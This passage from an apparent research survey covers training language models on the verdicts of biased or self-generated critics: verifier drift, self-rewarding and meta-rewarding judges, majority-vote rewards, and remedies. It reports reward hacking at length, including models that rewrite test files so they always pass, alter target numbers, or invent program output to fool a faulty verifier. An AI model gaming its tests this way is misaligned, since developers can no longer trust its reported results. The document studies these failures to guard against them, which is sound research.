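where $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The radius *r* measures how strict the verifier is, with a smaller radius rejecting more. Its bias is the distance between its centre and the true parameters.

For example, suppose a model is estimating a single quantity whose true value is 10. The verifier's centre is 10.4, and the first estimate, from a little real data, is 9.4. In each round, the model generates many measurements around its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. The strict verifier accepts measurements within 1 of its centre, and the lenient one accepts those within 2. The average of the accepted measurements becomes the next estimate.

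| Round | Estimate with strict verifier | Estimate with lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.40 | 9.40 |
| 1 | 10.12 | 9.68 |
| 2 | 10.32 | 9.87 |
| 3 | 10.38 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 10.40 | 10.16 |
| 15 | 10.40 | 10.38 |
| Limit | 10.40 | 10.40 |

The estimate converges to 10.4 with both verifiers. It gets there within about five rounds with the strict one, but takes more than fifteen with the lenient one and passes through the true value on the way. Close to the centre, each round removes about 71% of the remaining distance if the verifier accepts measurements within 1 of the centre, 23% if within 2, and 3% if within 3. Making the verifier harsher by narrowing its window around the same centre changes only the speed. A verifier that accepts higher values more readily than lower ones has a different centre, so the estimate ends up at a different value.

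Yi and colleagues prove a version of this for many parameters. If $\theta_k$ is the estimate after *k* rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

with ρ between 0 and 1. The noise term goes to zero if the number of accepted data points keeps growing from round to round. The true parameters don't appear in the formula. The original data affect only $\theta_0$, and their influence shrinks by the factor ρ each time.

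Early rounds can still improve a model when the verifier is biased, because the filter pulls high and low estimates towards the same point, which reduces the variance that comes from a small sample. Suppose the first estimates scatter around the true value of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.6, giving a mean squared error of 0.36. One round with the strict verifier reduces this error to about 0.11, because the fall in variance outweighs the new bias. Further rounds raise it again towards 0.16, the square of the verifier's bias. If the verifier's centre were at 11, the first round would already increase the error to about 0.55, and further rounds would raise it towards 1.

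A developer who watches only the first rounds could therefore conclude that a mildly biased verifier is good. For regression, the best time to stop depends on how uncertain the original estimate was and how large the verifier's bias is, and the developer usually doesn't know the size of the bias.

### How far the linear model carries over

Simulations of linear regression matched the theory. With a verifier whose bias was 1, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds, and it converged faster with stricter verifiers. With an unbiased verifier, filtered retraining consistently did better than unfiltered retraining.

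The second test used images of handwritten digits. Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. For each digit, they kept the 10% of images that a second network, the verifier, rated most likely to be real. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best filtered generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated severely, a failure known as *model collapse*.

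Much of that improvement came from information the generator had never received directly, because the strongest verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weaker ones the generator plateaued early or got worse. Even with the strongest verifier, the generator stopped improving before it matched the one trained on the full dataset. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to the 500 starting images and partly to the verifier, which rejected a disproportionate number of the images that were harder to generate. Keeping a fixed share of images for each digit can't correct this bias against rare or difficult images within a digit.

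The third test used a language model with 135 million parameters that summarised news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Quality rose at first and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining made no lasting difference. But the verifier that selected the summaries had access to the reference summaries, and the final evaluation counted shared words in the same way. So the experiment supports the prediction that good filtering helps, but it can't test what happens with a biased verifier.

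Convergence to a biased centre therefore has direct experimental support only in regression, and there is reason to expect language models to behave differently. The linear model can pass more often only by moving towards the verifier's centre, whereas a language model can find many kinds of answer that pass, including bad ones. Egashira and colleagues' models, for example, learned to write "python" and invent the program's output. Such training is better described as ending in a region of accepted answers than at a point, and parts of that region may be far from what the verifier's designer intended. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that natural language may not have a single true model to converge to.

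The linear result is most useful as a warning that raising the pass mark of a verifier that overrates confident answers would not make it neutral about confidence. A higher pass mark could even strengthen the verifier's preference for confident answers. Suppose confident and cautious answers have the same average quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier adds 0.2 to the score of each confident answer. If the pass mark is at the average, 58% of confident and 50% of cautious answers pass, a ratio of 1.16. If it is two standard deviations higher, 3.6% and 2.3% pass, a ratio of 1.58, and the share of confident answers grows about three times as fast on the log-odds scale.

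### Drift that needs no critic

Retraining can also change a model when nobody filters its output, because the learner has its own biases. Language evolution researchers call this process *iterated learning*, in which each learner picks up a language from examples the previous learner produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts the classical result that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges to their shared *prior*, meaning the expectations they had before seeing any examples.

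Suppose a base model would use a certain phrase in 90% of its answers. In each generation, a fresh copy of this model is trained on the previous generation's answers, and the phrase's new frequency is a weighted average of its frequency in those answers (weight 0.9) and in the base model's (weight 0.1). If the phrase appears in half of the original data, its share rises to 54% after one generation, 76% after ten and eventually 90%. The mathematics resembles that of Yi and colleagues' verifier, with the base model's prior in place of the verifier's centre. More data in each generation would slow the drift but not change its direction.

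Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a model's prior if learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. That condition may not hold, since neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, but they did observe the predicted amplification in an experiment on answer length.

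Roe and colleagues found much less amplification in the part of their study without preferences. In each cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output, and the planted traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also rare among the chat models. When the researchers repeated the later cycles of four runs that had shown it, using new random seeds, the trait usually didn't grow, and it never grew when they also retrained the first model in the chain.

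Iterated learning could explain these results. The traits were added artificially to models that lacked them, so a return to the original model's prior would make them fade. A bias that the base model already has would be more likely to grow. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports such growth in GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model. Its political text leaned further right with each round of retraining on its own output, even when countermeasures prevented model collapse. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

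A filter can counteract the learner's drift if it tests for the right thing. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, starting each time from the same base model. They scored how consistently similar meanings had similar sentence structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 around the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It followed a similar path when the original data were perfectly regular, so the removal of irregularities from the data doesn't fully explain the early rise.

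Guo and colleagues then compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random, and the other kept those that scored best on a larger model's tests of whether a reader could answer questions about them, draw consistent inferences and summarise them faithfully. Only the second filter preserved the systematic structure. Since both kept the same share, the difference came from which passages they selected. Like the regression results, this suggests that a critic's criteria matter more over many rounds than how much it rejects.

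### What a student inherits

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, including any the filter wrongly accepts. A few mistakenly accepted outputs can do little visible harm at first and still affect later training.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task in which such errors are easy to count. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing the test. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally changed the test when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping all solutions that passed, which left 15,599 examples. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, contained reward hacking. The filter could not catch them because a successful hack is a wrong solution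 that passes the test.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the students almost never hacked, so a routine evaluation at that stage would have looked reassuring. Reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward then brought out the cheating described earlier, in 80–90% of attempts for two Qwen models. Without the distillation stage, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and these two Qwen models were not among them.

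Even a very low starting rate of hacking can matter in group-relative training. If a model hacks in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain a hack that can earn a reward. If it hacks once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 0.1% of groups do. Distillation can raise a behaviour from the lower rate to the higher one without noticeably changing the model's average performance. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites this result together with evidence from Zhao and colleagues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours already present after pretraining.

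The students inherited a particular method of hacking as well as the tendency to hack. One distilled Qwen model hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the test so that it always passed. An undistilled Qwen model that discovered hacking during reinforcement learning instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models with hacked examples making up 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 training examples. Hacking began later and usually stayed lower with the 5% share. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, it levelled off at about 19% of attempts with that share. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shares led to a rate of about 80%, and the share affected only how soon the model reached that rate.

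Gupta and Joshi did not use a hacking student as the next teacher. If they had, the same filter would have accepted the student's hacks. One student hacked in more than 96% of its attempts in the final evaluation, so it would have filled the next dataset with hacks. Gupta and Joshi note that filtering on the true reward removes inherited hacking. That check is trivial for this arithmetic task, but most tasks that people want to distil lack one.

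### Learning from a weak critic's advice

An unreliable critic can still produce useful training data if something else checks the results of its advice. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, and the larger model revised each answer in response. The researchers kept a criticism only if the revised answer was correct and the criticism passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

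They then trained the larger model to behave as if it had been given the criticism, even when it hadn't. For each kept example, they moved the model's next-word predictions without the criticism towards its predictions with the criticism. In every round, the updated model wrote new answers and the small model, which stayed the same, criticised them.

Checking the revised answer limits the damage from a critic that is too harsh or too lenient. A criticism is discarded if the revision is wrong, whether because a harsh criticism led the model to spoil a right answer or because a lenient one left a wrong answer unchanged. A pointless criticism of an answer that stays right would pass this check, which is one reason for the second check.

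On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the larger model's average score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that until the end of training. On difficult science questions, which were tested with a different pair of models, the score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six epochs, then fell to 39.3% after ten. There were only 121 test questions, so much of that change could be chance.

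The quality of the criticisms mattered even without training. Jin and colleagues gave a frozen model 16 attempts at each of several graduate-level science questions. It solved 83.8% of them on its own and 90.4% with the small model's criticisms. When the researchers reused criticisms that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it solved 83.3%, slightly fewer than on its own.

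## When the model is its own critic

Jin and colleagues kept their small critic fixed while the larger model learned from it. In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them, so every update to the model also changes the critic. If the critic has a bias toward harshness or leniency in one round, training on its scores can make that bias stronger, weaker or different in the next.

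### How a lean can feed on itself

A toy model separates two influences on the critic:

$$\text{next lean} = a + g \times \text{current lean}$$

Here *a* is the lean that each round of training adds regardless of the critic's verdicts. The *feedback gain*, *g*, is the share of the current lean that carries over to the next critic. The table shows what happens if the critic starts with no lean and *a* is 0.1.

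| Round | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 1.00 | None |

If *g* is below 1, the lean settles at *a*/(1 − *g*). If *g* is above 1, the lean grows without limit in the model, though a real critic eventually reaches the end of its scale. The three cases look similar for the first few rounds, and most of the experiments below ran no longer than that.

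A developer could measure *g* by having each round's critic score the same set of answers. The answers don't change, so any change in their average score comes from the critic. In the toy model, each change is *g* times the previous one, so averages of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.3 in successive rounds would mean that *g* is 0.5. For a selective lean, such as one towards long answers, the developer would track the gap in scores between long and short answers of equal quality. Several results from the experiments below are relevant to *g*, although the experiments weren't designed to measure it.

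A critic's bias can also stay constant while the policy keeps changing. With a moving reference, even a small constant bonus for one style eventually makes that style dominant, as the previous section showed.

### A judge that improves with the policy

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made the idea widely known. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the scoring examples, and they kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

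In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, unless the scores were equal, and DPO trained the next model on these pairs. Only the ranking mattered, so being equally harsh or lenient toward every answer would not have changed the pairs.

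The table shows the results. The first model had only the supervised training, so the three models cover two rounds of self-rewarding.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge even though the new data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had become better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. If so, sharing weights between the model and its critic can reduce some of the critic's errors as well as reinforce them.

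The judge could have become more biased even as its judging improved. The agreement figures come from a fixed set of human-written answers, but the judge next scored the model's own answers, which had more than doubled in length. A judge could rank the human-written answers more accurately and still overrate very long ones.

Answer length grew by a factor of 1.42 in the first round of self-rewarding and 1.64 in the second. This is consistent with a preference for longer answers that strengthens each round, but the second round also used 6,942 preference pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first. More training with an unchanged preference could have had the same effect. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, which may also favour longer answers, but the researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. Scores fell on some standard benchmarks, including grade-school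 mathematics, where they dropped from 60.3% to 57.7%.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave the same model a third role, *meta-judge*, in which it compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and chose the more accurate one. DPO then trained the model on both pairs of answers and pairs of judgments.

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 new prompts and judged every answer 11 times. To train the model as a judge, the researchers used the answer to each prompt whose 11 scores varied most. After the first two rounds, they stopped training it to judge and trained it only to write answers.

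The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control. But the meta-judge's own biases grew sharply after one round of training.

| Meta-judge's choice | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Prefers the judgment shown first, when both give the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |
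| Prefers the judgment shown first, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |

A meta-judge that favors higher scores trains the judge to give them. If the judge gives one answer a 3 on one attempt and a 5 on another, a meta-judge that nearly always picks the higher score will train the judge toward the 5, regardless of the answer's quality. When the researchers had each round's judge score the same answers from the original Llama model, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds of training.

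This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring *g*, since the answers stayed the same while the critic changed. Calculating *g* also requires the average after the first round. If that average was 4.4, the two changes were about equal and *g* was about 1. If it was 4.5, *g* was about 0.5. Either estimate of *g* could be too low, because scores so close to the maximum of 5 have little room to rise.

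As more answers scored near the maximum, the judge became less able to tell them apart. This affects a ranking, whereas a uniform rise in scores would not. The judge's use of scores such as 4.75 and 4.9 partly offset the problem, although its instructions implied whole numbers. The preference for whichever judgment came first also persisted, despite a procedure that showed each pair in both orders and reweighted the results. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, this preference hindered further improvement of the judge in the third round.

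The judge also benefited unevenly. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for ordinary self-rewarding. When each judge instead picked its own best and worst answers, the final agreement rates were almost identical, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but not through the later rounds.

The bias towards longer answers was easier to contain. When several answers had similar scores, the researchers chose the shortest of the top group as the preferred answer and the longest of the bottom group as the rejected one. Average answer length then stayed near 2,000 characters in all four rounds. The meta-judge also favoured long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

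An outside critic does not always train a better model. When a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters chose the answer pairs in the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, versus 27.9% when the model judged its own answers. The outside model may have favored longer answers more strongly.

### Decline in the third round

Other experiments from the same year found that self-rewarding could stop working after two rounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replaced the written judgment with a score that DPO leaves behind in the model itself. This *implicit reward* measures how much more probable the last round of training made an answer:

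$$r_t(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y)}{\pi_{t-2}(y)}$$

The experiments started from two models already trained with DPO on external preference data, and compared the implicit reward with a prompted self-judge. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model and critic | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
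| Zephyr 7B, self-judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, self-judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

Three of the four runs lost between 4.9 and 6.9 points in the third round, and one of them ended below its starting point. The fourth peaked in the first round.

The formula suggests one reason an implicit reward is risky. In the ideal case, the best policy under a KL penalty with the same β multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which here is $\pi_{t-1}/\pi_{t-2}$. The new round therefore repeats the previous round's change. If one round raised a style from 50% to 67% of answers, doubling its odds, the next would raise it to 80% and the one after that to 89%, with no new evidence that the style is better. The critic's bonus for the style stays the same from round to round, so in the toy model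 *g* is 1 and *a* is 0.

Real training only approximates this, and Chen and colleagues used two safeguards against it. They subtracted a length penalty, which reduced the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers from 1,031 characters to −21, and they mixed in some of the original preference data. The decline still happened, so a bias towards length is unlikely to explain all of it.

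They hypothesize that seeing the same prompts in every round hurt the model. The meta-rewarding experiment used new prompts in each round, and even its ordinary self-rewarding model kept improving on the same benchmark through the fourth round, though the last gain was small. On a harder benchmark, that model's score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the fourth round. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts.

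Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *CREAM* that the strength of the starting model also matters. They ran two rounds of self-rewarding with implicit rewards on two models with about 7 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks. Llama 3 stayed almost level, going from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Llama 2 fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%. When the labels came instead from an outside reward model that also had access to correct answers, Llama 2 rose to 58.9% and then 59.4%, which shows that it could learn from good labels even though it could not produce them.

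The same experiment gives reason not to blame every decline on a growing lean. The researchers had successive versions of the self-rewarding Llama 3 rank the same answers. They ordered only 39% of pairs the same way after the first round and 46% after the second, fewer than expected by chance. A strong lean passed from one critic to the next should make their rankings agree. The low agreement suggests unstable verdicts instead, although these figures come from the model whose accuracy held up, not the one that declined.

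### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since the models were much weaker than current ones. Their tasks were also mostly open-ended, so it was hard to tell when a self-judge was wrong. Later work more often uses problems with checkable answers. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, the model judges the individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers.

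Other methods don't use a written judgment. One has the model answer a problem many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. Others reward answers that the model produces with high confidence. These methods don't use the correct answers in training, but researchers can use them afterwards to check the rewards.

The most systematic comparison is by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competition benchmarks. At first, training on the majority vote among the model's own answers matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell.

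They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts across five kinds of self-generated reward. Nearly all the settings eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

How a run failed depended on the reward. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%. Models trained on this reward wrote answers that were too short. Rewards based on average confidence per token avoid this problem but encourage repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting was one of the two methods that declined most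 slowly.

### Why agreement can replace accuracy

He et al. attribute both the early gains and the later risk to *sharpening*, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. With majority voting, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the model's most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If β is 1 and the reference model is updated to the latest policy every round, a most common answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

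In one test, researchers trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls, though. The proof assumes that each problem's majority answer never changes. Accuracy would then approach the share of problems whose initial majority answer was right, and stay there. For accuracy to collapse, training on some problems has to change the majority answers to others. For example, a policy could answer "1" to every problem. Its attempts would then all agree and earn the full reward, even though almost all would be wrong.

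The accuracy of the rewards also needs care. A reward is correct if it matches the one that scoring against the true answer would have produced. Gupta and Joshi report that in a majority-vote run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

The share of rewards that are correct can fall even if no majority answer changes. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42, and ten attempts give 40 three times, 42 once and six other numbers once each. Because 40 is the majority answer, the three attempts that give it earn a reward they shouldn't, and the attempt that gives 42 earns nothing when it should be rewarded. The other six correctly earn nothing, so 60% of the rewards are correct. Once training has made all ten attempts give 40, every reward is wrong.

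For this reason, the two kinds of accuracy often differ widely early in training. In work by Zuo and colleagues that the survey also describes, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. High reward accuracy at the start can therefore be falsely reassuring, because part of it comes from disagreement that training will remove.

In another study in the survey, the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose. Training can also do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Across three models in a study by Lin and colleagues, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it already solved often and stops solving those it solved only occasionally.

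### Does it matter that the critic moves?

A self-generated reward can come from a frozen copy of the model or from the current one, and comparing the two shows the effect of shared weights. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhao, Kang and colleagues in which the reward was the model's confidence in its own answer. The policy began exploiting the frozen scorer around step 100, while training with the current model as the scorer stayed stable for all 150 steps.

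A critic that keeps changing may be harder to exploit because a trick that works on one version may not work on the next. But other researchers, including He and colleagues, found that rewards of the same kind collapsed in longer runs. The evidence suggests that changing the critic can delay failure but not prevent it. Even a small amount of outside verification helps much more than changing the critic.

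### Why small sets of problems are safer

The same rewards can work well when a model trains on a small set of problems, including the ones it has to answer. In this approach, called *test-time training*, the model sees the test questions but not their answers, and practises on them using its own majority vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

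Sharpening can explain much of such a gain. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts and scatters the rest among many wrong answers. The majority vote is then right, and training on it can raise the success rate from 30% to nearly 100%, because the model learns to consistently give the answer it could already find by voting. If the 37% figure for correct majority answers comes from the same run, sharpening would produce a score close to the final 40.2%.

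He and colleagues conclude that small training sets change the model only locally, whereas large ones shift its behaviour as a whole. The way group-relative training works may explain this. Once every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, all the advantages are zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A small set soon reaches this point, but a large one keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, so any habit that makes answers agree, such as a favourite number, can keep earning rewards across thousands of problems.

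Training on a small set of problems can help even when the majority answer is wrong, because strengthening a wrong answer to one problem can bring out a right answer to another. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most rewarded answers were mostly wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before training. These two were favourable cases, because the model had also learned to solve them when it trained on them directly.

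Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the reward. In one experiment the survey describes, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Problems from the 2024 competition may also have appeared in training data, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is weaker evidence for majority voting than it first appears.

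### What theory guarantees

In January 2026, a theoretical analysis offered a more optimistic account of repeated self-rewarding. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, assume that the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer:

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$$

Each round trains on *n* pairs of the model's own answers and uses the current model as the reference. In the toy model, the critic's lean is the difference in reward between two equally good answers, which here equals their log-odds. In the ideal case, each round produces the best policy under a KL penalty, which raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. This multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, so *g* is 1 + 1/β, which is always above 1, and *a* is 0. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 60% against an alternative at 40% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% in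 three rounds.

The theory treats this growing confidence as stabilisation. Its central quantity, the *policy condition number* κ, is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, κ is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. A high κ means that the model has low confidence in its most likely answers. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single round leaves such a model with low confidence on a share of prompts that grows with the square root of κ/*n*.

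Their main theorem covers *T* rounds. Let $y_T^*$ be the final model's most likely answer and δ a small tolerance. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives this answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

$$\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \quad\text{where}\quad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers in any round, and *c* is the smallest probability that any model in the run assigns to its most likely answer. The second term of $B_T$ contains the initial condition number, κ₀, and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds of training overcome a poor initial model.

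The formula supports a weaker conclusion. By definition, *c* includes the initial model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/*c*, and the second term can't start larger than the first. With *c* at 0.04 and *n* at 10,000, $B_T$ is at most 10 after one round, 6.1 after two and 5.2 after three, and it never falls below 5. Further rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two. *c* is also tiny for long answers. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, 1/√*c* is about 194, and 10,000 pairs per round would be too few for the bound to be useful, unless the hidden constants are small.

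The proof also requires that the class of models considered contains the best policy, and that all answers have the same length. The equal-length condition excludes the drift towards very short answers that He and colleagues observed when they rewarded probability. The reward in the proof also differs from the judges in the 2024 experiments, which wrote out an assessment and gave a score from 0 to 5. Fu and colleagues cite Self-Rewarding Language Models as an example of rapid early gains that level off, but the win rate in that paper rose by 5.4 points in one round and 5.1 in the next, so it hardly levelled off.

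The most important limitation is that the theorem's bound doesn't measure whether an answer is right. The answer $y_T^*$ is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt with near-certainty fully satisfies the guarantee.

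## What corrects a leaning critic

A model that is confident in a wrong answer can't detect the mistake from its own judgments, so the most direct remedy is to add verdicts from a source it doesn't control. Developers can also correct the critic's verdicts arithmetically, retrain the critic as the policy changes, or vary the criteria and the judges. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error, and that only seven studies had tried a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning.

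### Mixing in a trusted checker

Egashira and colleagues repeated some of their arithmetic runs, using a correct verifier in place of the faulty one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau caused by the planted error into a delay. The same frequency only slightly slowed a collapse, and preventing the collapse took the correct verifier on every second step.

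A group of four answers shows why the interval matters. The faulty verifier passes right answers and anything that contains the trigger.

| Answer | Advantage, faulty verifier | Advantage, correct verifier | Average, one correct step in ten | Average, one in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with trigger | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| Right, without trigger | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
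| Wrong, with trigger | +0.58 | −1.00 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| Wrong, without trigger | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.66 | −1.37 |

When the correct verifier handles one step in ten, training still encourages wrong answers that contain the trigger. In this group, the verifier has to handle more than about 37% of the steps before training discourages those answers. Even then the trigger keeps spreading, because answers that contain it do better on average than answers that don't.

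The same thing happened in most of the experiments. The faulty verifier's false-acceptance rate still rose to 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier passed everything, so the policy could learn only from the steps that used the correct verifier. This probably explains why rare correct steps were enough to fix the milder cases. A policy that opens with "Certainly" still does mostly sound arithmetic, which a correct verifier can reward, whereas a policy that invents program output soon produces almost no right answers.

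When the critic is too harsh, a second checker only needs to review the rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small language model that reviews answers a rule-based checker has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the policy's score and 6% to the time per training step. But it can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may replace some harshness with leniency. Its developers didn't report how many wrong answers it accepts.

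### Sparse truth for models that judge themselves

One outside check per problem can be enough to correct a policy that trains on its own majority vote. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each mathematics problem eight times and sent only the most common answer to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the proof succeeded, the attempts with that answer earned the reward. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on the same 7,500 problems with each of four kinds of reward.

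| Model | Known correct answers | Proof check on the majority answer | Language-model judge | Majority vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

Training with the proof check matched training on known answers, even though the check was far from perfect. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. However, it accepted only 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Most of its errors came from the software that translates each problem into a formal statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem.

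When a proof fails, the policy gets no reward from it, and if every attempt in the group were given zero, the policy would learn nothing from them. Chen and colleagues instead reward each less common answer according to how many of the other attempts outside the majority agree with it. Suppose four attempts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. With the settings in the paper, the advantages are −0.02 for the majority answer, +0.84 for the second most common and −2.42 for the lone answer. The method therefore favors the second most common answer, which helps only if that answer is often right. It scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than giving every attempt zero.

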